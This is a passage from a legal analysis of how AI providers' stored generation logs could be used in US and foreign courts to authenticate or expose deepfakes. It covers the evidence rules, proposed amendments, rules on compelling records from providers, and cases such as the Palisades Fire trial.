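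The stored record matters only if Reed's picture is a copy of it. When relevance depends on a fact like this, Rule 104(b) has the judge ask only whether a jury could reasonably find it. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the committee, which drafts amendments, wants to apply this test to all questions of relevance. That change would not affect Cole's position.

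### Authenticating the stored record

Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims. Cole claims the stored record is an extract from the provider's log. An employee who knows the logging system and exported the entry could testify to that. The judge should then let the jury see the record, even if Reed's lawyer doubts the clock's accuracy, and the jurors would decide how much that doubt matters.

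The same low bar helps Reed, who can testify that he took the picture. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, told its members that a party can now answer even a credible deepfake claim with a witness who recognizes the people in the video. He cited a federal court in eastern Virginia that accepted a witness's testimony in that situation. A New York appeals court instead excluded a video as a deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that parties would now have to disprove fakery every time.

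Rule 901(b) lists ways to authenticate an item, and 901(b)(9) is the closest fit for a log. Under it, a party can authenticate an item with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines 19 federal opinions that discussed this rule between January 2020 and April 1, 2026. In 12 of them the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Only two parties had relied on 901(b)(9) to get their evidence in, and both were among the 12. In the other 17 cases the judge or the opposing lawyer raised the rule, and ten of the parties offering the evidence succeeded anyway, usually because another method was available. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge.

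These figures come from a small set of written opinions, none of them about a generator's log, so they can't predict how often courts would admit one. The individual rulings are more useful. Several judges gave weight to the word "accurate" and required more than Rule 901(a) normally does. In an Eighth Circuit case, by contrast, location data from an Apple AirTag was admitted through a witness who didn't know how the device worked internally. Jurors know roughly what an AirTag does but not what a generation log does, so Cole would be wise to have an engineer explain how the server sets its clock, how often it fails to record an output, and who can write to the log.

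Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has called for the repeal of 901(b)(9) because it confuses whether an item is genuine with whether the system behind it is reliable. The committee agreed that the rule was an odd fit but didn't want to remove it without further study. The Texas Law Review essay also favors keeping it for now, since ordinary computer records, such as a log's timestamps, could otherwise reach a jury with no check on their accuracy.

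### Certificates in place of a witness

Cole might not need the engineer at trial. Rule 902 lets a party authenticate some records with a signed certificate from a qualified person, as long as the other side gets written notice and a chance to inspect the records. Rule 902(11) covers business records, 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A provider could certify the stored record under 902(13) and could certify the exported copy under 902(14) by showing that its hash matches the original's.

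A court may reject a certificate that covers only the paperwork and not the reliability of the information in it. In a 2025 criminal case in New York, *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages with a certificate of authenticity. The judge declined to admit them all in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. In a 2023 Mississippi case, a judge rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address the accuracy of the system. Capra's memo for the committee suggests that the *Gogic* judge may have erred by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity. A provider's lawyer should still write a certificate that would satisfy a stricter judge.

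Certification under 902(13) settles only whether the record is authentic. Under the official note to the rule, the other side can still argue that the information in the record is unreliable, so Reed could accept that the entry came from the log and still claim that somebody had planted it.

### Whether a machine's record is hearsay

Hearsay is, roughly, a person's assertion made outside the trial and offered to prove that the assertion is true. A server that automatically writes 9:06 p.m. beside a picture is not a person, so federal courts have generally treated such entries as outside the hearsay rule. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had placed automatically were not hearsay. It distinguished them from a marker that someone places and labels by hand. The Advisory Committee takes a similar view of AI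 output. Cross-examination is the usual remedy for hearsay, but AI output, in Furman's words, "cannot be cross-examined", so the committee wants other rules to test whether it is reliable.

Some of what a provider stores comes from people. A prompt is an instruction, not an assertion, so Cole could use it to show what somebody asked for. The name on the account is an assertion, because the customer typed it to say who they were. The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), admits records that a business regularly makes and keeps, if a person with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event recorded. But a customer has no duty to the provider to be accurate, so a court may refuse to take the name as proof of identity unless the company checked it, for instance against a payment card. If Cole can show by other means that Reed opened the account, the name becomes Reed's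 own statement, which the rules let Cole use against him.

The employee's written conclusion that the two pictures match is also hearsay, and it fits the business-records exception poorly. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a railroad's accident report was not a business record because the railroad had prepared it mainly for litigation. A provider that ran such searches for newsrooms every day could argue that the searches had become part of its business. But Cole would do better to have the employee testify, or an outside expert who has compared the files.

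If a search of the log found nothing, Reed would turn to Rule 803(7), which lets a party use the absence of an entry in business records as evidence that something didn't happen, provided the business regularly kept records of that kind of event. The Mexican land archives in *Luco* would probably have met that condition for the month in dispute. A log whose users can delete entries or switch off recording would not clearly meet it.

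### When a criminal defendant can demand a witness

Suppose prosecutors charge Reed with fraud for offering the picture in court. The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Under Supreme Court decisions since 2004, this right covers "testimonial" statements, broadly those that people make to provide evidence for a prosecution. The stored record isn't testimonial, because software wrote it long before any investigation. A certificate that only confirms that a copy of the record is accurate doesn't normally require a live witness either.

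The search report is testimonial if the employee wrote it for the prosecutors. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use laboratory analysts' sworn certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine. The majority also reasoned that a clerk who searches an archive and certifies that a record isn't there creates new evidence against the defendant and has to face cross-examination. A prosecutor who wanted to use a provider's signed "no match" to defend an incriminating video would therefore need to call the person who ran the search as a witness.

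Sending someone else to explain the report may not work. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using an expert to tell jurors what an absent analyst had found. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's report without reading it out, though most appear to forbid it, according to research by the committee's academic consultant. The committee has put off any amendment until the law is clearer. An expert who personally compares the disputed file with the stored copy would avoid this problem, so providers have another reason to keep copies as well as fingerprints.

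Only the accused has the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses. If Reed offers a log extract in his own defense, the prosecution can challenge it under the ordinary rules of evidence but can't invoke that right. Neither side can invoke it in Cole's civil case, though Reed's lawyer can question the provider's employee under oath before trial.

### The search report as expert evidence

An employee who says "I looked at both pictures and they seem the same" may be giving an ordinary opinion. An employee who says that two fingerprints differ by only 18 of 256 bits, and that unrelated pictures almost never come so close, is using specialized knowledge. That brings in Rule 702, on expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not true:

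1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

Judges apply this standard before the jury hears the expert. For Cole's expert, sufficient data would include which records were searched and which candidates were rejected. Reliable methods would require a measured rate of false matches in a log of that size, which is hard to obtain, as earlier sections described. Under the fourth condition, the tests must be relevant to the disputed file, so good results on recompressed photographs would be weak evidence that the search works on a picture recovered from a screenshot. OpenAI's claim that its Sora search had "high accuracy" would not satisfy a careful judge by itself.

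The Texas Law Review essay includes an opinion from *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States*, a 2021 New York case about the federal food-benefits program. The judge suggested that authenticating an algorithm's output would require an expert report, but authenticating the underlying data would not. Courts would need almost the same distinction to assess a provider's log.

The table sets out how each part of the provider's evidence would probably fare.

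| Evidence | Is it hearsay? | Likely way in | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored picture and time | No, a machine wrote it | Certificate under 902(13) | Somebody planted the entry, or the clock was wrong |
| Name on the account | Yes, the customer typed it | Business record, or Reed's own statement | The provider never checked it |
| Similarity score | Probably not | Expert under Rule 702 | Nobody has measured the false-match rate |
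| Employee's conclusion | Yes, in writing | Live testimony | The employee made it for the case |
| Report of an empty search | Yes, in writing | Live testimony, or 803(7) for the missing entry | The log has gaps |

Because this log holds a full copy, jurors could compare the two pictures themselves, and the score would be needed only to explain how the provider found the record. An expert might still have to rule out that the two pictures were generated separately from similar prompts.

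### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, which leaves a gap if no expert testifies. A records clerk could print a page with the word "match" on it and certify the page without knowing how the software reached that answer. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes between evidence that everybody knows is AI-generated and evidence that might secretly be. Cole's dispute involves both, because the search output openly comes from software and Reed's picture is the suspected fake. The committee has drafted a rule for each kind of evidence.

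Proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence that is openly machine-generated. The draft that the committee published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as drafted, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In testimony included in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and finding none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that other kinds of AI evidence were already reaching courts without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

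On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the draft and decided not to republish it yet. The new version covers products of "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, except in unusual cases, such as when convincing validation tests show a low error rate. It also requires notice to the other side.

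This version would not cover a log's timestamps, since the committee meant to exclude things like emails and data extracted from phones. It would probably cover a search that relies on a neural copy detector, since Furman's example of AI evidence is a program that compares two works of art to determine similarity. It is less clear whether it would cover PDQ, which computes its codes by a fixed formula. Reed's lawyer could argue that any software that applies a cutoff makes a "decision", and Cole's lawyer could reply that this would make a ruler artificial intelligence too.

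Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges would consider what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. Providers' current internal searches would do badly on access. A provider would do much better if it let an outside expert run a batch of test files through its search.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

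Draft Rule 901(c) sets a two-stage test for suspected deepfakes such as Reed's picture. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must first present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If that party succeeds, the judge admits the item only if the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second stage, because the witness may sincerely believe that a good fake is real.

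The first stage looks difficult for an honest challenger. At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anybody could produce evidence of fabrication if nobody can detect the best fakes. Capra agreed that this was difficult but thought that other signs could be enough, such as the device an item came from. In a September 15 memo, he proposed adding a list of such signs to the note, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). The list includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and the known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item. Brinsa, a technology commentator, counts eight signs and says at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself.

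A log match would be stronger evidence than anything on that list. If the provider's record predates Reed's picture, shows no upload and includes a copy that looks the same, Cole has clearly met the first stage. Even without a matching picture, the provider's account records could show that Reed had used its generator, though millions of honest people use generators too. A search that finds no match doesn't help Cole at this stage. Reed might use that result to rebut a claim that a particular company's tool made the picture, if the company kept complete logs.

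At the second stage, Reed would need the judge to believe that the chance of fabrication is below 50%. An empty search could decide a close case. Suppose the other evidence leaves the judge thinking there is a 60% chance that a picture is fake. With the worked example's 40% coverage, an empty search of the providers' logs would lower that to 49%, and the judge would admit the picture. With 10% coverage, the chance would fall only to 58%, and the judge would exclude it. Since nobody knows the real coverage, a judge should be reluctant to let an empty search decide the question.

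A match would be hard to overcome, though less so if people often retouch real photographs in the provider's editor. If nobody does, the likelihood ratio is 360, and Reed's other evidence would have to bring the probability of fakery below about 0.3% before the match is considered. If one real clip in 50 is edited there, the ratio falls to about 17 and that threshold rises to about 5.5%. A note in the log that the request included no upload would rule out most innocent edits and bring the ratio back up. Judges would also have to decide whether a sharpened photograph counts as fabricated by AI "in part", a phrase the draft doesn't explain.

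At both stages Cole would have a procedural advantage. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible isn't bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege. So the judge could probably read the provider's search report when deciding whether to admit the picture, even if the report were hearsay that the jury could never see. The judge might still want to hear how reliable the search was before relying on it.

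The draft would also make it harder to admit a genuine recording that matches a planted record. In the previous section's example, a woman makes a recording on her phone and learns that a provider has a record of it. Her opponent could use that record to meet the first stage. She would then have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic, and under the draft note her own testimony would ordinarily not be enough. The phone itself, a dated copy she had sent to a relative, or another recording of the same event could provide the missing proof. Under today's rule, her testimony would usually get the recording to the jury, and she could explain the planted record there.

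If the judge admits an item under 901(c), the other side may still challenge it before the jury, just as a defendant may challenge a confession that a judge has found voluntary. The draft doesn't let lawyers argue that no video can be trusted anymore. The note cites Rule 403 and a 2019 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration that text messages are easy to fake, because nothing connected the demonstration to the defendant's case. A match in a provider's log connects the claim of fakery to the item in the case.

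### How well people judge without records

Capra defended a stronger role for judges partly on the ground that they see many disputes and will gain experience, while jurors see one. An experiment gives reason to doubt that experience will help much. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University showed 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text to 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, and asked which were authentic. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text.

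Participants tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, but to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. People with legal training did no better, and confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy. The test had only 28 items, so the overall score may partly reflect which fakes the researchers chose. That choice less easily explains why legal training gave no advantage, since everyone judged the same kinds of material.

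Participants in the experiment judged items on sight. A juror with a log match would instead compare two pictures and decide whether one is a copy of the other. The experiment didn't test that task, and people are probably much better at it. The results therefore strengthen the case for outside records.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would lower the initial burden in 901(c). A challenger would need only a specific, articulable reason to believe AI had generated or materially altered an item. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. Courts would routinely consider the item's origin, chain of custody and technical screening, but no single tool would be decisive. For Cole, the lower burden would make it easier to start an inquiry while the provider still had a record. It would also let a liar with a plausible story force somebody with a genuine recording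 to prove its authenticity.

### The rulemaking in 2026

The committee has not adopted either rule. In May it judged that an amendment for deepfakes was unwarranted "at least for now", largely because few courts had faced the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had surveyed federal trial judges in January. Of the 931 who replied (45%), fifteen reported a deepfake challenge. Of the rest, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, as 901(c) would, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change.

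The survey counts challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a case behind one judge's answer, in which a confidential informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material.

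Opponents on the committee argued that judges have long handled forgeries and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. Shapiro warned that the rule could encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. The federal defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment. Furman considered AI fakes different from old forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially persuasive as sound or video. The disagreement led the committee to postpone the question and hold a small conference at its autumn meeting.

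That meeting took place in Boston on October 15, 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she does not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting them. She added that companies use separate watermarks, so no single check covers all content. She expected the watermarks to improve but never to be fully dependable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people can't tell media made by recent models from authentic material, and that making it now takes little money or time. Hany Farid and an official from the US standards agency were also on the panel.

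A log search doesn't depend on visible traces of AI, so Anderson's pessimism about detection is not a reason to doubt it. Her point about watermarks applies equally to logs, because each company would have its own log and a court would need to know which company to ask.

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, wrote in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the meeting should settle whether the two rules were necessary. Riana Pfefferkorn, who wrote an early article on deepfakes in court, argues that judges already have the tools they need, according to Starling Lab's summary of her talk (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee, which must approve any draft before the public can comment on it, next meets on January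 5, 2027.

According to the Texas Law Review essay, Rule 707 could take effect no earlier than December 2029, even if the project survives. Furman told the committee in May that 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the draft were published that summer, and the committee did not publish it. So for the next three years Cole would have to work with the existing rules. Under those rules, Reed's own testimony would probably get the picture to the jury, and the log match would give jurors a reason not to believe it.

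### The Canadian approach

Canadian law sets a similarly low bar for authentication. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, which applies in criminal cases, a party must offer evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic document is what it purports to be. The Act covers records held by outsiders in more detail than the US rules do. Under section 31.3, a court presumes that a record-keeping system is sound if a business that isn't a party stored the document in the ordinary course of its work and not under the control of the party offering it. The other side can rebut this presumption with evidence to the contrary. A provider with no stake in the case would fit this description well, so a prosecutor could quite easily satisfy this requirement for a stored log entry.

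That convenience carries the danger seen in the Horizon cases, because an accused person can seldom find faults in a private system. Under the Act, a party may prove these facts by affidavit, and the other side can cross-examine the person who swore it as of right only if that person is an adverse party or under an adverse party's control. The accused would need the court's permission to cross-examine an outside provider's employee.

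In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), Ontario's Court of Appeal also warned trial judges to assess the reliability of electronic evidence rigorously, even when it is admissible, and not to give it more weight than its reliability justifies. The court overturned convictions that rested heavily on electronic messages because the trial judge had not adequately considered the possibility that someone else had faked them. For a generation log, a judge would need to ask who could have used the account and whether the match might be false, even after the provider had proved that its system stored the entry correctly.

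## How provider records reach a court and what has happened there

Cole's lawyer had the provider's record only because the provider sent it. A provider that isn't a party to a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer a customer's data, so in practice someone has to compel disclosure. In the US, a prosecutor can get nearly everything the provider still holds, while a criminal defendant or private litigant may get little more than the name on the account.

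### What prosecutors can compel

The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. According to Lawfare, Congress worried that people would lose their privacy once companies held their messages, and it defined the covered companies broadly, hoping the law would survive new technology. The two kinds of provider it covers are electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

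Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators need stronger justification to get more revealing records. A subpoena gets the customer's name, address, payment details and login times. A court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant, gets other records that don't reveal what anyone wrote. To get the content, investigators normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. They can also require a provider to preserve what it has for 90 days while they apply, and can renew that requirement once.

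These tools work best when investigators already know the account. Someone with only a disputed picture needs the provider to search every user's records, and there is one similar precedent. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify an unknown user from the prompts they had typed. Known words are easier to search for than an altered picture, but a warrant with a picture attached would take the same legal form.

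A defendant could challenge a warrant for a reverse search under the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe particularly what officers will search, because the search covers millions of customers whom nobody suspects. The objection is weaker if investigators receive only the few closest matches.

### What the Act may keep from everybody else

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Stored Communications Act generally bars covered providers from disclosing the contents of communications. The Act's exceptions include warrants and the customer's consent, but not subpoenas from criminal defendants or private litigants, which courts have generally let providers refuse.

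It isn't settled whether the Act covers AI providers, because a prompt goes to a machine rather than another person and Congress wrote the definitions with email in mind. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many AI chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories of provider. The government also seems to think the Act applies. Stanford's internet law center, Stanford CIS (2026), examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent treated ChatGPT prompts and responses as stored communications. The agent cited three parts of the Act without deciding which kind of provider OpenAI was.

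A California murder case could change which providers the Act restricts. Adrian Pina, charged with killing his brother, subpoenaed Snap and Meta for the private contents of his brother's accounts, hoping to find violent posts that would support a claim of self-defense. According to TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, both companies refused, citing the Act. The California Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the Act didn't restrict them, because their business models let them access and use customers' information for their own purposes. The companies took the case to the California Supreme Court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) page still listed it as pending there in July 2026.

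If that reasoning survives, it would apply to providers that train on customers' chats, because training is clearly a business purpose. It is less clear whether it would apply to traffic that a provider only scans for abuse.

Even if the Act applies, it protects only content. A provider may give a private party the account name and dates of use in response to a subpoena. It is less clear whether the provider may say that its system made a particular picture. The law defines contents to include any information about the substance of a communication, and confirming a match arguably reveals what the customer received. But the person asking already has the picture, so confirmation probably discloses very little that is private. A cautious provider could still refuse until a court rules.

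Consent can get around the problem when the suspected forger is a party to the lawsuit. Cole could ask the judge to order Reed to export his account history or to authorize the provider to release it. But Reed might have deleted the picture first, or used an account he doesn't mention. If Cole finds out, the judge can punish Reed for either.

Consent does not help a criminal defendant who says that a stranger fabricated the recording against him. Prosecutors must hand over favorable evidence they hold, but they generally have no duty to get records from an outside company. A single match in the provider's logs could clear the defendant, but if the Act applies, only the prosecution, which is relying on the recording, can compel a search.

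### Private lawsuits

A litigant who sues the provider itself is in a much better position to obtain its records. In April 2026 a woman who was afraid of her ex-boyfriend sued OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by April 17, eight days after she filed. The New York Times and other publishers also obtained their sample of 20 million conversations as plaintiffs against OpenAI.

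When the provider is not a party to the lawsuit, the customer may also object. In June 2026 a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed a subpoena for an OpenAI user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026) reports that Fischer considered the chats legal research and work product (material prepared for litigation). By contrast, Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) reports that in February a federal judge in Manhattan, Jed Rakoff, held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered what a criminal defendant had generated with a consumer AI tool.

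Neither ruling would help Reed much. He could argue that the picture was work product because he made it for his lawsuit, but he would have to admit making it. Even then, a court would be unlikely to protect the drafting of a forged exhibit.

### What delay does

Suppose somebody clones a woman's voice through an app that uses a provider's API, and the provider keeps its generation logs for 30 days. She hears the recording on day 10. If she persuades the police to act, they can have the provider preserve the records that afternoon.

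If she sues instead, she may not know whom to name. If she files against an unknown defendant on day 20, she ordinarily can't send subpoenas until the parties have met to plan the exchange of evidence, which is impossible while one of them is unidentified. She can ask the judge for permission to subpoena early, but if the judge takes two weeks to decide, the log will be gone. She could also send the provider a letter asking it to keep the record, but a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to comply.

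### Requests across borders

Most of the large providers are American, but many disputes arise in other countries. The traditional way to get records from the US is a treaty request, which passes from one government to another and then to a US court, and often takes many months. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the US can make agreements that let another country's authorities send orders directly to American companies, and it has done so with Britain and Australia. In England, the legislation behind these orders gives the power to investigators and prosecutors, not to defendants.

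The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026. An authority in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to comply. Authorities can request a user's identity when investigating any crime. To get content, they need a judge's approval, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. They can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and can extend this by 30 days.

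The regulation covers services for which storing data is a defining feature, so it fits a chatbot that saves conversations better than a generator that doesn't store its pictures. An order reaches only data that the provider holds when the order arrives, so a ten-day deadline doesn't help if the generation log was deleted the day before. The regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, so people suing over a deepfake can't use it. A suspect can ask for an order to the extent that national law on defense rights permits, which is more than US law offers.

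A foreign order may also conflict with American law, since the Stored Communications Act can forbid an American provider to give content to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement with the US. The EU and the US opened talks on an agreement in 2019. Without one, the provider can object, and a court in the country that issued the order decides whether to uphold the order.

The table assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers the provider.

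| Who asks | Account name and dates | Stored pictures and prompts | Power to freeze records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prosecutor | Subpoena or court order | Warrant | 90 days, renewable once |
| US criminal defendant | Subpoena | Customer's consent | Only through a judge |
| Private litigant, provider not sued | Subpoena | Customer's consent | Only through a judge |
| Private litigant suing the provider | Discovery | Discovery, as judges have ordered | Provider must preserve once it expects the lawsuit |
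| EU prosecutor | Production order | Production order from a judge | 60 days, plus 30 |

### The Palisades Fire trials

No court is known to have decided whether a file was synthetic based on a provider's record. But provider records have reached juries, and the best-documented example is the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver in Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of lighting a brush fire just after midnight on January 1, 2025. They argued that it smoldered underground for a week and became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people.

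The *Criminal Complaint* (2025) filed by ATF, the federal agency that investigates arson, describes three exchanges Rinderknecht had with ChatGPT. On July 11, 2024, he asked for a painting of a burning forest, a crowd running from it, and rich people laughing behind a gate marked with a dollar sign. The complaint reproduces the image ChatGPT returned. In November he wrote that he had burned his Bible and felt liberated. On the night of the fire, during his call to 911, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

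Agents obtained records from OpenAI and found ChatGPT images on Rinderknecht's phone, and Judge Anne Hwang refused to suppress the images in April 2026 (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). When a phone holds the same image as the provider's log, each is good corroboration for the other. Because the images were on the phone, prosecutors could probably have shown them to jurors without OpenAI's help.

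The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Trial Memorandum* (2026) describes how prosecutors planned to get the evidence admitted. They would offer the OpenAI records with a business-records certificate under Rule 902(11), alongside records from Uber, Apple, phone companies and others. They classified what Rinderknecht typed as his own statements and cited the hearsay exception for statements about a person's state of mind. The memorandum doesn't separately address ChatGPT's replies. The defense hadn't agreed to the parts on digital evidence or on Rinderknecht's statements.

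A certificate was a reasonable choice. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, which is in the same circuit, relied on a 2025 appeals decision that had approved certificates for social media records (*Second Order on Pretrial Motions*, 2026). Neither Newsday (2026) nor Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind*, reports whether Hwang accepted the certificate or relied on an agent's testimony.

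Newsday reports that prosecutors introduced material from OpenAI and showed jurors the burning-forest prompt in their opening statement. Michael Montevidoni, a lead ATF agent, testified about more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT, which he said Rinderknecht had used as a diary. The interactions included requests for dozens of images about wealth and destruction. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that jurors also heard that ChatGPT had told Rinderknecht the scenes he wanted were too violent, and that he swore at it.

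On June 10 Hwang gave the jury a limiting instruction. According to Luciano-Adams, Hwang told jurors they could consider the ChatGPT records, internet searches and other media only as evidence of Rinderknecht's possible motive, state of mind or intent, not as evidence that he had committed the arson.

Nobody disputed that the images were synthetic. The prosecution's argument depended on it, because the pictures mattered only as things Rinderknecht had asked a machine to draw. Agents found the records through his account, so OpenAI didn't have to match a disputed file against its log, choose a cutoff or estimate a false-match rate. The case is a precedent for admitting a provider's records, but it gives almost no guidance on whether a match proves that a picture is synthetic. A judge would have much more reason to test a match offered for that purpose, because it could be evidence on the central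 question.

The cigarette question shows another limit of accurate records. Rinderknecht had made a screen recording of himself calling 911 and typing the question. The ATF agent who wrote the complaint thought Rinderknecht was manufacturing evidence of an innocent explanation. OpenAI's record could confirm what he typed, but not whether he meant it. Likewise, a generation record could confirm what someone requested, but not whether they requested it to plant evidence.

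Investigators used data from T-Mobile and AT&T to look for other phones near the hilltop and found none, but by the time the investigation began on January 10, Verizon no longer had its data from the night of the fire. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, pointed out that agents could therefore have missed other people. A lawyer could fairly make the same criticism of a search of AI logs that found nothing.

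The first trial ended on June 26 without a verdict. Ten of the 12 jurors favored acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn't Guilty* (2026), and Hwang set a retrial for October 19. On November 20 the second jury convicted Rinderknecht of arson and destruction of property by fire, the only two counts it considered. The first trial had also included a count of setting timber on fire. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) gives the sentencing date as March 17, 2027.

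Jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence, according to *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026). So the change in outcome can't be credited to the OpenAI records, which hadn't persuaded most of the first jury.

Prosecutors in an Ohio murder trial used synthetic media in a similar way when they played an AI-generated song. In September 2026 the jury convicted Caleb Flynn, a pastor and former American Idol contestant, of murdering his wife, Ashley. IBTimes UK's *AI-Generated Song Played in Murder Trial Raises Questions* (2026) explains that the song mattered because of its links to a device, a relationship and the other evidence.

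### A fake that the judge spotted by eye

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, the origin of a video was the issue. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, used an authentic video of a witness to generate a new one and offered the result as genuine. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Objection SustAIned*, the judge noticed a monotone voice and facial expressions that repeated as if on a loop. The judge dismissed the case in September 2025.

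A log search would have added little to the finding that the video was fake. If the judge had been 95% sure and a search of the providers' logs had found nothing, the judge's confidence should have dropped only to about 92%, assuming the 40% coverage from the earlier worked example. A less careful judge might have taken the empty search as a reason to admit the video.

The log would have been more useful for deciding what to do about the fake. An account and a date could have shown which plaintiff made it and whether they made it after the lawsuit began. That matters to a judge choosing between a warning and dismissal, because dismissal also punishes any plaintiff who didn't know about the fake.

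The defendants would first have had to identify the generator, since subpoenaing every provider over one exhibit would be too expensive. A judge could more easily have ordered the plaintiffs to name the tool they used and produce their account history, and dismissed the case if they refused.

Generators have improved since 2025, and a judge who sees nothing wrong with a more convincing fake has no obvious reason to order a search of the provider's records. Something else would have to raise suspicion, such as a witness who remembers giving a different answer from the one in the video.

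### The Biden robocalls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. The case remains the clearest public example of a provider tracing synthetic media to an account.

Pindrop, a voice-security firm, first analyzed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. ElevenLabs then investigated and had suspended the responsible account by January 26, Bloomberg reported at the time. Pindrop's analysis pointed to one provider, and that provider's own records identified the customer. ElevenLabs didn't publish how it found the account, so outsiders can't tell whether it compared audio, searched for the words of the script or used some other method. Searching for the script would have been easy, since the company stores the text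 that customers turn into speech.

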